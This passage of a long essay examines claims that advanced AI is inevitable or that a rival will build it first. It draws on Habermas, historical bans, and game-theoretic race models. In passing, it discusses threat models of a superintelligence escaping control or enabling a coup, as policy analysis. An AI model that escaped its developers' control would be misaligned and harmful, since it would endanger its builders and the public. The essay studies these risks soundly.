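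Honneth makes a similar criticism in *The Critique of Power*, objecting that the theory divides social life into a "norm-free" sphere of strategic action and a "power-free" lifeworld. Neither description fits very well, since employees have strong views about fair pay and people who share a home exercise power over one another.

The best reply is that Habermas's system differs from Schelsky's technical state. Schelsky believed that science would find the best solution to each problem. Habermas claimed only that money and administrative power can coordinate people who have not agreed on anything. Such coordination can be efficient and still have bad results, as when a market distributes cigarettes.

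Habermas also wanted to keep the system within limits. According to Ethical Politics' *The Roots of Critical Theory*, he feared that its demands would intrude on the lifeworld, and he compared this intrusion to an empire colonising a traditional society. He regarded it as a loss of freedom that people should resist. In his earlier essay, he also argued that only institutions can ensure that people keep to the patterns of the economy and the administration. Markets need laws of property and contract, and citizens can argue about those laws and change them.

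This reply refutes the charge that Habermas had become a second Schelsky, but part of Greven's criticism still holds. Someone who mainly defends the lifeworld's borders has less to say about what happens inside companies and ministries, where people make many decisions about technology. In 1990 Habermas wrote that complex societies cannot reproduce themselves unless they leave the logic of a self-regulating market economy intact. That may be true, but it is also a claim of necessity, and he gave much less argument for it than he would have demanded from Schelsky.

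### Four questions for a claimed necessity

Habermas never drew up a checklist for such claims. These four questions are a reconstruction from his essays and the criticisms of them:

1. For which end is it necessary?
2. Who chose that end?
3. Do those who cite the constraint help to produce it?
4. Could the parties change it together?

Asking what the goal is separates the technical part of a claim from the practical part. Engineers can check whether reprocessing spent nuclear fuel is a good way to recover plutonium, but everyone else can still ask whether they want the plutonium.

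Asking who chose the goal brings back into view the interests that Habermas thought had disappeared. If voters chose it knowingly after a long debate, a minister who cites the resulting constraint hides nothing. But sometimes nobody can remember choosing the goal, or the people who chose it will not bear the burdens.

It matters whether speakers help to produce the constraint they cite, because they may be describing their own conduct as something outside their control. An electricity company that keeps building reactors can truthfully say that the country needs somewhere to put the waste. No vote will make the existing waste less radioactive, but the amount produced next year depends partly on the company. Still, someone who helps to cause a problem can be right about it. Two neighbouring countries may each arm because the other does, and each may be right that the other is dangerous.

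The question about joint change extends Habermas's idea of interaction. He was more interested in whether people could reach agreement through free discussion than in how to make sure everyone kept to it. A shopkeeper who would rather rest on Sundays may feel forced to open because the shop across the road does. German law removes most of this pressure by keeping nearly all shops closed on Sundays. This works because inspectors can easily see whether a shop is open. It works less well near the Dutch border, where customers can drive to shops that German law does not cover.

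## The argument that advanced AI will be built whatever anyone decides

A ban on advanced AI would have the same weakness as the Sunday law if it left out anyone able to build it. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think every such ban will fail in the end. Their essay mixes history, economics and metaphor, but its argument comes down to six steps:

1. Advanced AI is physically possible.
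2. Once the inventions that a technology depends on exist, somebody soon works out how to build it.
3. AI that can replace human workers will give whoever adopts it a large and quick advantage, and nothing else will give them the same advantage.
4. Attempts to prevent a technology with such an advantage always fail eventually.
5. So somebody will eventually build advanced AI.
6. So nothing that anyone decides now can change when it arrives, what form it takes or who builds it.

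Few people who work on AI now dispute the first step. The third step is why Barnett and colleagues expect AI to replace workers rather than help them. They point out that a cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They nearly state the sixth step outright when they write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same way", whatever we choose. This claim is much stronger than the fifth step and needs its own evidence.

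### What drives technology along

Barnett and colleagues think a problem often has only one efficient solution, so people who have never met will find the same one. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found street grids, irrigated fields, tax officials and a standing army in a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years. The eyes of humans and octopuses also evolved separately and have much the same parts. This argument is nearly the same as Schelsky's "scientifically best one way", and it faces the objection Greven made to Schelsky, that most problems have several workable solutions. Drago points out, for example, that humans have two eyes and spiders have eight.

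Unlike Schelsky, Barnett and colleagues argue that people will build what the structure of the problem allows because they are rewarded for it, so their argument could fail if a law removed the reward.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes a more careful claim, the *technological completion conjecture*. Provided that "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour the sand determines where the piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills up. Similarly, even a capability that nobody is working on gets easier to reach as knowledge and instruments improve, until a tiny effort is enough.

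The condition concerns research in general. If governments stopped only AI research, the condition would still hold, because progress in chips and mathematics would continue and would make AI easier to build for anyone who tried. But the conjecture may be false, and Bostrom explains how. Some capability might be physically possible and still too difficult ever to reach. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, although other research goes on. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example, so nobody can use the conjecture to prove that such a ban is impossible. (The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, an encyclopedia entry, leaves out the words "important basic", which makes the claim broader than Bostrom's.)

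Bostrom is much further from Schelsky than Barnett and colleagues are. He says people might never use a capability they have obtained, and that the consequences depend on laws, culture, individual choices, and the order in which technologies arrive.

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe asks why technology should follow a fixed path. He treats both parts of determinism, technology's independence and its power to shape society, as matters of degree. He argues that determinists and their critics can both be right, because they often look at different scales. Someone who follows one laboratory for a year sees engineers disagree about designs, while someone who compares societies over centuries sees that most end up with writing, metal tools and guns.

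Dafoe proposes that war and trade select among societies, a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. Societies try different techniques and ways of organising themselves. Those that gain wealth and military strength conquer the others, outcompete them or frighten them into imitation. Japan, for example, kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries and fell far behind in weapons. American warships arrived in 1853, and twenty years later Japan had a railway and a conscript army.

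This leads to something like Schelsky's conclusion that a society has to adapt to its techniques, but here the pressure comes from other societies and would weaken if they stopped competing. Bostrom makes this point in a shorter essay with the same title, also from 2009. In the past, a country that gave up growth risked becoming weaker than its neighbours, who could then invade it or force it to reform. A single world order would have no neighbours, though Bostrom warns that it might also be immune to revolt. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* makes a less drastic point against Barnett and colleagues, that humanity coordinates badly today but may improve.

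### Simultaneous inventions and failed bans

People often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium with an electric current. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, a month before Frank Whittle ran one in Britain. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes a list of at least six men who claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently. The sociologist Robert K. Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining.

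These cases show that inventors are often replaceable. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But the cases don't show what happens when governments try to stop an invention, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Bell. This sample is also biased, because inventions that nobody made left no patents.

Some technologies took a very long time to appear or spread. Drago mentions a Greek machine from the second century BC that tracked the heavens, and says nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. If they are right, the incentive was missing, and the example doesn't count against Barnett and colleagues' argument. Drago disagrees, because people can push a wheelbarrow. Barnett and colleagues could reply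 that the fifteen centuries after the Greek machine were still only a delay, but anyone worried about AI would welcome a delay that long.

Barnett and colleagues also list bans that failed. Catholic monarchs in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain prohibited the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which gave the government a back door. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

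In each case the technology already existed, and governments were trying to stop it from spreading. These cases are a good analogy for a trained AI model, a set of files that a thief can copy, but a worse one for training the next frontier model, which takes huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make.

Nuclear weapons are a better test, as Barnett and colleagues say, because they have no substitute. The United States built the bomb in 1945 and other countries followed, which fits the argument. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have it in the 1970s, and even now only nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Limiting advanced AI to nine owners would help a lot if the danger is misuse by many governments or criminals. It would not remove the danger of a developer losing control of a superintelligence,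 because that could happen with a single owner.

### From "eventually" to "whatever anyone decides"

Bostrom remarks that it may be hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour after setting out, but easy to predict that she will be at her destination after five. Even if somebody will eventually build advanced AI, what happens before then may still matter a good deal.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the fifth step leaves open. Let p be the chance that somebody builds advanced AI in a given year if nobody has built it yet. If p stays the same, the chance that advanced AI exists after n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero. The average wait is 1/p years. To use invented figures, if p is 20 per cent, the average wait is five years, and a treaty that cut p to 2 per cent would stretch it to fifty. After ten years, the chance that advanced AI existed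 would be 89 per cent without the treaty and 18 per cent with it. Advanced AI is inevitable in both cases, but most people now in middle age would live to see it without the treaty and might well not if the treaty were in place.

Whether advanced AI would even eventually be built depends on how p, the yearly chance that someone builds it, changes over time. If governments got better at enforcing the treaty, so that p started at 2 per cent and halved every year, the chance that anyone would ever build advanced AI would stay below 4 per cent. Kulveit's point about coordination amounts to this. Cheaper chips and better training methods raise p, so a treaty that never changed would get weaker every year.

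Barnett and colleagues partly concede the point about timing. They say people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and claim only that we seem unable to give it up entirely. They end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes little sense if nobody can change when the technology arrives. Drago makes the same complaint about Marx, who called the revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to bring it about.

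The form a technology takes is also open. Drago gives the example of energy, where fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, but governments and investors funded renewables well before they could compete, and now they can. Someone in 1970 could safely predict that people would want much more electricity, but could not have deduced from this how much of it would come from coal. A technology's effects also vary with the setting. Printers in China had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but it had much less effect there than in Europe, partly because written Chinese uses thousands of characters.

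Someone who believes advanced AI is inevitable can still object to rushing it. *Water Above the Ocean* defends a form of technological determinism, but argues that the path taken matters and that going faster leaves less time to adapt. For instance, governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work may have little reason to treat them well. A country that saw this coming could use ten extra years to change its constitution or spread ownership of the machines that do the work.

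It can also matter who builds a technology first, even when several people discover it independently. It hardly mattered whether Hall or Héroult found the method for producing aluminium, because the metal is the same either way. But it mattered a great deal to bomber crews in 1944 which side had jet fighters. AI is more like the jet engine in this respect, because its developers decide what to train it to do and who may use it.

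Habermas wrote that social interests determine the direction, functions and pace of technical progress. Even if the fifth step were true, people could still choose all three. Someone who moves from the fifth step to the sixth without noticing gives up those choices without a reason.

### Technologies that people held back

Drago also objects that the argument cannot be tested. Barnett and colleagues begin with technologies in general and later narrow their claim to those that offer a decisive advantage. Whenever people leave a technology alone, a defender can then say that its advantage cannot have been decisive. Estimating the advantage without relying on whether people adopted the technology avoids this problem.

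The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would fall mostly on others. One case is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the forgone benefit at one to ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists has helped hold back even research into geoengineering. But the temptation is weaker than one would expect from this estimate, because a cooler planet benefits everyone and a company cannot easily charge for it. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from geoengineering,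 nuclear power, and trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

In "Paths Untaken", a 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argued that people had delayed, abandoned or never built many promising technologies that others had thought inevitable. He has a longer list, with about 160 candidate cases, and says that many of them need much more analysis. Some will probably have to be removed, because giving up on a technology that works badly is not restraint. Electric cars, for example, lost to petrol cars a century ago at least partly because their batteries were poor.

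Recombinant DNA is a clearer case. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, and by 1982 American regulators had approved insulin from modified bacteria. This shows that researchers can pause promising work and use the time to make it safer. They did not give the technology up, however, and the conditions for a pause were unusually good because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and hardly any industry existed to object.

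Human germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo in a way that its descendants can inherit. CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, has made this feasible since about 2012. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. Dozens of countries prohibit the practice. The rules did not stop He Jiankui, but they kept his experiment from quickly becoming a business. By 2025, however, American start-ups were raising money to work towards one.

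Barnett and colleagues have a fair reply to cases like this. They admit that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but say it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. An edited child also takes about twenty years to grow up, so a government that forbids germline editing gives up very little over the next several elections. The ban is therefore weak evidence that governments would forgo a technology that could pay off within months.

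Mirror life is closer to superintelligence in one way, because scientists called for restraint before anyone could build it. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and argued that nobody should create them. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror life, so experts can turn against a goal of their own field before it is within reach. But they gave up a line of research rather than a product with paying customers, and chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without a living cell. They also thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so it is too early to say whether the restraint will last.

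### Whether AI pays too much to resist

None of these technologies was expected to bring as much money and power as AI, or to bring it as soon. In a discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, one participant argued that politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than on nuclear power, because a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. This seems right but incomplete. The same participant thought that much would depend on what accidents happened and how the public reacted. One incident has already had some effect, since Amodei cited the 2026 attack by a swarm of AI agents as a reason to slow down.

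AI may enrich companies quickly but strengthen armies slowly. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity have broad but delayed effects on military strength, partly because they work through the productivity of the wider economy. If AI follows this pattern, a country that held back for two years would not be defenceless, and the selection pressure that Dafoe described would act slowly enough to leave time for negotiation. But AI, unlike electricity, could speed up its own development, which might shorten the delay considerably, so this evidence is only mildly reassuring.

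AI is also easier to copy than a reactor. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone who gets hold of its files can run it on far fewer chips than the training took. But if the leading developers stopped, those behind them would have no newer models to copy and would have to make the next discoveries themselves, at their own expense. A halt would probably be easiest to enforce at the frontier, since only a few organisations can afford to train a frontier model and their data centres are hard to hide. Enforcement would get harder as better training methods made smaller data centres sufficient.

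The cases AI Impacts collects all concern harm to other people. A factory owner can profit from poisoning a river if someone else drinks from it. A superintelligence that escaped control would harm its builders too, so they have a selfish reason for restraint that the factory owner lacks. The "large and quick advantage" in the third step therefore depends on what the builders believe about the danger. If governments came to think they would probably lose control of a superintelligence, building one would no longer look like an advantage. Builders who think the risk is small will still want to go ahead, and those who think it is large may too if they fear a rival's superintelligence even more.

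## The argument that a rival will build it first

The race argument starts from fear of a rival's superintelligence. Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the essay on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon mankind has ever developed, and that "the United States must win". He wants America to act quickly because he thinks it could lose.

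He also stood to gain from persuading people, though his premises could still be true. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays.

### Five premises

In its strongest form, the argument needs all of these:

1. A rival is trying to build superintelligence, or will try once it sees what is at stake.
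2. Whoever builds it first gains decisive and lasting power over everyone else.
3. The rival's having that power would be worse than the extra danger that comes from hurrying.
4. Hurrying keeps us ahead.
5. No agreement could keep both sides from building it.

Aschenbrenner did not claim in 2024 that China was already racing. He expected it to start once its leaders understood what AGI would mean for national power, and he thought it could catch up. China could already make chips that were good enough, though dearer to run. In ten years it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the whole United States has. It could steal whatever algorithms it lacked. (What China's leaders actually want is disputed.)

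Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to argue that superintelligence would give decisive military power. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition of about the same size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of twenty to thirty years. He expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive.

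But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and that swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them. An attacker would have to destroy or intercept nearly every warhead, since a few that got through could destroy several cities. The premise of decisive power is therefore much less certain than the Gulf War comparison suggests.

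The argument's most morally serious premise is that a rival's victory would be worse than the danger of hurrying. Dictatorships have always ended, partly because soldiers refuse orders and crowds fill the streets. Aschenbrenner fears that a ruler with perfectly obedient robot police would face neither problem and could stay in power for good. This possibility is frightening, and the extent of surveillance by some governments today makes it seem less remote. But weighing a rival's victory against the danger of hurrying requires some estimate of how much danger a race would add, and Aschenbrenner never gives one.

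He is more doubtful than many of his followers that speed alone keeps a country ahead. In 2024 he thought Chinese spies could easily get into American laboratories, and if a rival can copy a country's research, speeding up that research speeds up the rival too. He wanted the laboratories secured before anything else.

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" and gives a good reason. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each would keep thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly kept a hundred extra would have gained almost nothing. If both had agreed to keep none, a hundred hidden warheads would have been decisive. He thinks an AI treaty would be like an agreement to keep none, because a few months of secret work could put the cheat permanently ahead.

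### Who accepts the premises, and who stops short of racing

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, defended racing four days after Amodei proposed to slow down. He thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, that the rest of the world builds on. He thinks China already leads in open-weight models, since users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy is right that open weights conflict with Amodei's plan, which assumes that a model's owner can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Nobody can withdraw a file that strangers have copied. But Qwen's popularity does not show that second place is fatal, because a country that loses customers this year can win them back later.

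In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose a race for superintelligence even though they believe it would be decisive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They compare a country that alone possesses superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and they consider a moratorium implausible. But they expect rivals to sabotage any project that aims at such a monopoly, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They want states to use this threat to deter each other from trying. In an interview with Lawfare, Hendrycks added that nobody can assume one country will have a substantial lead over another.

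### Competition as a constraint

The pressure in the race argument comes from rivals, whereas in Schelsky's theory it comes from a society's own technology. Karl Marx described pressure from rivals in *Capital* (1867), where he explained why kind factory owners worked children as long as cruel ones did. An owner who shortened the day would have higher costs than his competitors and lose his customers. Marx wrote that competition acts on each capitalist as an "external coercive law", whatever he wishes.

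Marx's best evidence is an 1863 petition in which twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's, asked for a law to limit children's working hours. They deplored the long hours but said no agreement among the manufacturers could end them. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries the following year.

The German political scientist Elmar Altvater applied the idea to countries in *Sachzwang Weltmarkt* (1987), a study of Brazil whose title means "the world market as material constraint". Brazil owed foreign creditors a great deal and had to earn the money to pay them by exporting goods at world prices. That left its government little room to build industry for Brazilians' needs or to protect the rainforest. Altvater used Schelsky's word, *Sachzwang*, for an arrangement of debts and markets that people had made.

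Habermas's criticism that supposed constraints hide choices has to be modified for this kind of constraint. A single Staffordshire potter could fairly answer that he had no choice worth having, because if he alone cut hours he might go bankrupt and the children would work for somebody else. But the potters and Parliament together could and did change the hours. Similarly, if the premises of the race argument are true, it is no use telling one government that it is free to stop. But a government that says nothing can be done is also mistaken, because it overlooks what it could do jointly with its rival.

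The potters were subject to Parliament, which had inspectors to enforce its law. No such authority governs both the United States and China, so they would have to monitor each other. The race argument is therefore strongest where cheating is easy and hard to detect, and its strength depends on monitoring as much as on AI.

### When holding back makes sense

A simple game shows what each side's decision depends on. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. The invented payoffs below are for our country, and the other country's are the same with the roles reversed.

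| | They hold back | They race |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 1 |

Joint restraint is worth the most to us, 4, because nobody risks losing control of a superintelligence. Racing alone is worth 3, since we win but run that risk. If both countries race, the outcome is worth 1 to us, and if only we hold back, it is worth 0. Let q be the probability that the other country holds back. The expected value of holding back is then 4q, and the expected value of racing is 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. So we should hold back if q is greater than 1/2.

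Game theorists call this game a trust dilemma. Neither country wants to race for its own sake, and two countries that trust each other can hold back indefinitely. Without that trust, countries with the same wishes will race.

Suppose the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5. If q is the chance that the other country holds back, racing now pays 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is always one more than holding back. Each country should therefore race whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust no longer helps, because even a country that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing.

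Much therefore depends on whether a government would rather win alone or have nobody build superintelligence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) and *The Manhattan Trap* give opposite answers. The first treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for losing control of AI. Safety work in the model only slows a country down, so the conclusion that everyone neglects it follows from the assumptions.

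Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Their payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table matches their text only if the second player's payoff is listed first.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above one in nine. They conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. That follows from their payoffs, but a government that values winning alone at 11 would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

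Fear of losing control of a superintelligence can lower the payoff a government expects from racing alone, say from 5 to 3, and so move it from one game to the other. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), written in the week of Amodei's essay, the economics blogger Noah Smith said that somebody needed to make both sceptics and China "properly scared". Fear on one side is not enough, because the other side may still expect the higher payoff from racing alone.

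Even in the prisoner's dilemma, inspection can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose the two countries agree to hold back, and inspectors have a probability d of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to resume racing. Cheating has a payoff of 5 if it is not caught in time and 1 if it is, or 5 − 4d on average. Keeping the agreement has a payoff of 4, so it is the better choice once d is above 1/4. Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties amounts to saying that d is too low, because inspectors would discover the cheating only after it had succeeded. That is an empirical claim about data centres, and governments can raise d by developing better inspection methods.

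*The Manhattan Trap* also gives an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the American government sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, which it considers just as bad. Building is then half as risky as holding back. If these numbers are right and nothing can change them, the race argument succeeds. But an agreement with inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent would make holding back safer.

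Real developers can also choose a speed somewhere between racing and stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two firms continuously choose their speeds while safety research advances at a steady rate. It examines a pattern in which the firm behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause unless they are too far beyond what is safe, in which case both race. Under this pattern, the refusal of the firm behind to slow down is no reason for the leader to keep going at full speed. The article's footnotes suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

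Laggards do seem to be a particular danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found evidence of this in an experimental game. In every round, unsafe development earns more points than safe development, even when both players choose it, but it also adds to the risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent, both would do better if both were safe.

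### How enmity affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up, whereas the games above treat safety as something a country has or lacks. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

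A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them start with the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = μ/(ne). Since safety cannot exceed 1, the equilibrium is

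s = min(1, μ/(ne)).

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, safety and the chance of disaster are both 1/2. If e falls to 0.5, safety rises to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent when e = 1 and still 60 per cent when e = 0.5.

The drop from 1/2 to zero is dramatic, but it depends on the teams' ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting two teams and μ = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

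| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

AI developers today publish test scores and use each other's products, so the bottom row is probably the most realistic. In that row, lower enmity reduces the danger but does not make the race safe. The table also shows a problem for arms control, since inspectors would give each side more knowledge of the other. But Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

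Some of these quantities can't be changed. The technology mostly determines μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Enmity, e, depends partly on what a rival would do with superintelligence and partly on politics, including what governments promise each other and say about each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that nations could lower it by sharing discoveries, merging their projects or agreeing on common aims. An official who tells the public that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction is in effect setting e at 1, and colleagues who believe this have a reason to cut safety.

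Enmity can exceed 1, in which case a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory, though Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", meaning that nuclear war was better than losing. They warn that similar reasoning in an AI race could lead officials to accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI.

### What the models leave out

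In both models, the players can only build AI and choose how carefully to do it. They cannot steal a rival's AI, sabotage its data centres or start a war. Theft makes a lead less valuable, and the possibility of attack makes it more dangerous, so leaving them out makes the race argument look stronger than it is.

The model also treats each country as a single player. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which uses a similar two-player race, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too. American developers compete with each other as well as with China, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not end that competition unless both governments enforced it at home. People within a country also have different payoffs. A company's founder may gain enormously from winning, while a translator in the same city gains little and faces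 the same risk of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues may also make the race look worse than it is, because they treat safety purely as a handicap and assume that teams cannot learn safety methods from one another. But some safety research makes products more reliable and easier to sell, and a developer that finds a better method can publish it.

The models are most useful for showing which assumption produces which result. No one can use them to work out what a government would accept in return for safety, and an invented payoff of 3 looks as plausible on paper as one of 5.

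### Whether racing defeats its own aim

Katzke and Futerman challenge the race argument using its own premises. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the first superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that states care most about their own survival. In that case, they argue, China would see an American project that was about to succeed as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres and chip factories while it still could.

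Katzke and Futerman consider three ways America could avoid this danger and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and America would have no reason to. America might hide its project, but the power stations and huge data centres would be hard to hide. Or China might not attack because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Spying adds another difficulty, because America loses its lead if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

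Even if America builds superintelligence first, it would need a very fast leap in capability to gain a decisive advantage, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But a fast leap would also leave researchers the least time to work out how to control the system. An AI that could defeat the Chinese army could also defeat the American one if it escaped control.

Even if a superintelligence obeyed orders, the few officials or company heads who gave those orders would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens that America would have over China. That would make a coup far easier, so a race meant to protect democracy from dictatorship could end democracy at home.

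The argument works against anyone who holds the strong form of the premise of decisive power. Advocates can avoid much of it by saying that AI brings a large but gradual advantage. China would then have less reason to attack, and researchers would have more time. But coming second would also be survivable, which would greatly weaken the case for accepting a high risk to come first.

Katzke and Futerman are less convincing about how easily states could verify a ban. Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see enough to threaten the other side's security. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence largely avoids this problem, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell their frontier models to ordinary customers, so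 an inspector would have to decide whether a training run was for next year's product or for something far more dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race: America could be overtaken, the race could start a war, and humanity could lose control of AI. They are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that China would strike first. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over data centres. But a strike could quickly become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could go into a crisis expecting to win. Taiwan makes much of the world's advanced chips, which gives America and China another reason to fight over it.

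They add that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Similarly, a country that learned how to make AI safer could share the method without waiting for a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that fear of a rival's dominance is as much a reason to cooperate as to race, since an agreement that stops everyone also stops the rival.

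### The advocates' answer

Aschenbrenner had already conceded some of this. He wrote that a neck-and-neck race would leave no margin for safety and that a narrow victory would probably be "pyrrhic". His remedy is a bigger lead. A country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by stopping for six months at the most dangerous point. On this view, restraint today lets China catch up and so brings about the race that supporters of restraint fear. Once China saw that it could not win, America would offer to leave it alone and share the peaceful benefits of AI if China accepted limits on the technology.

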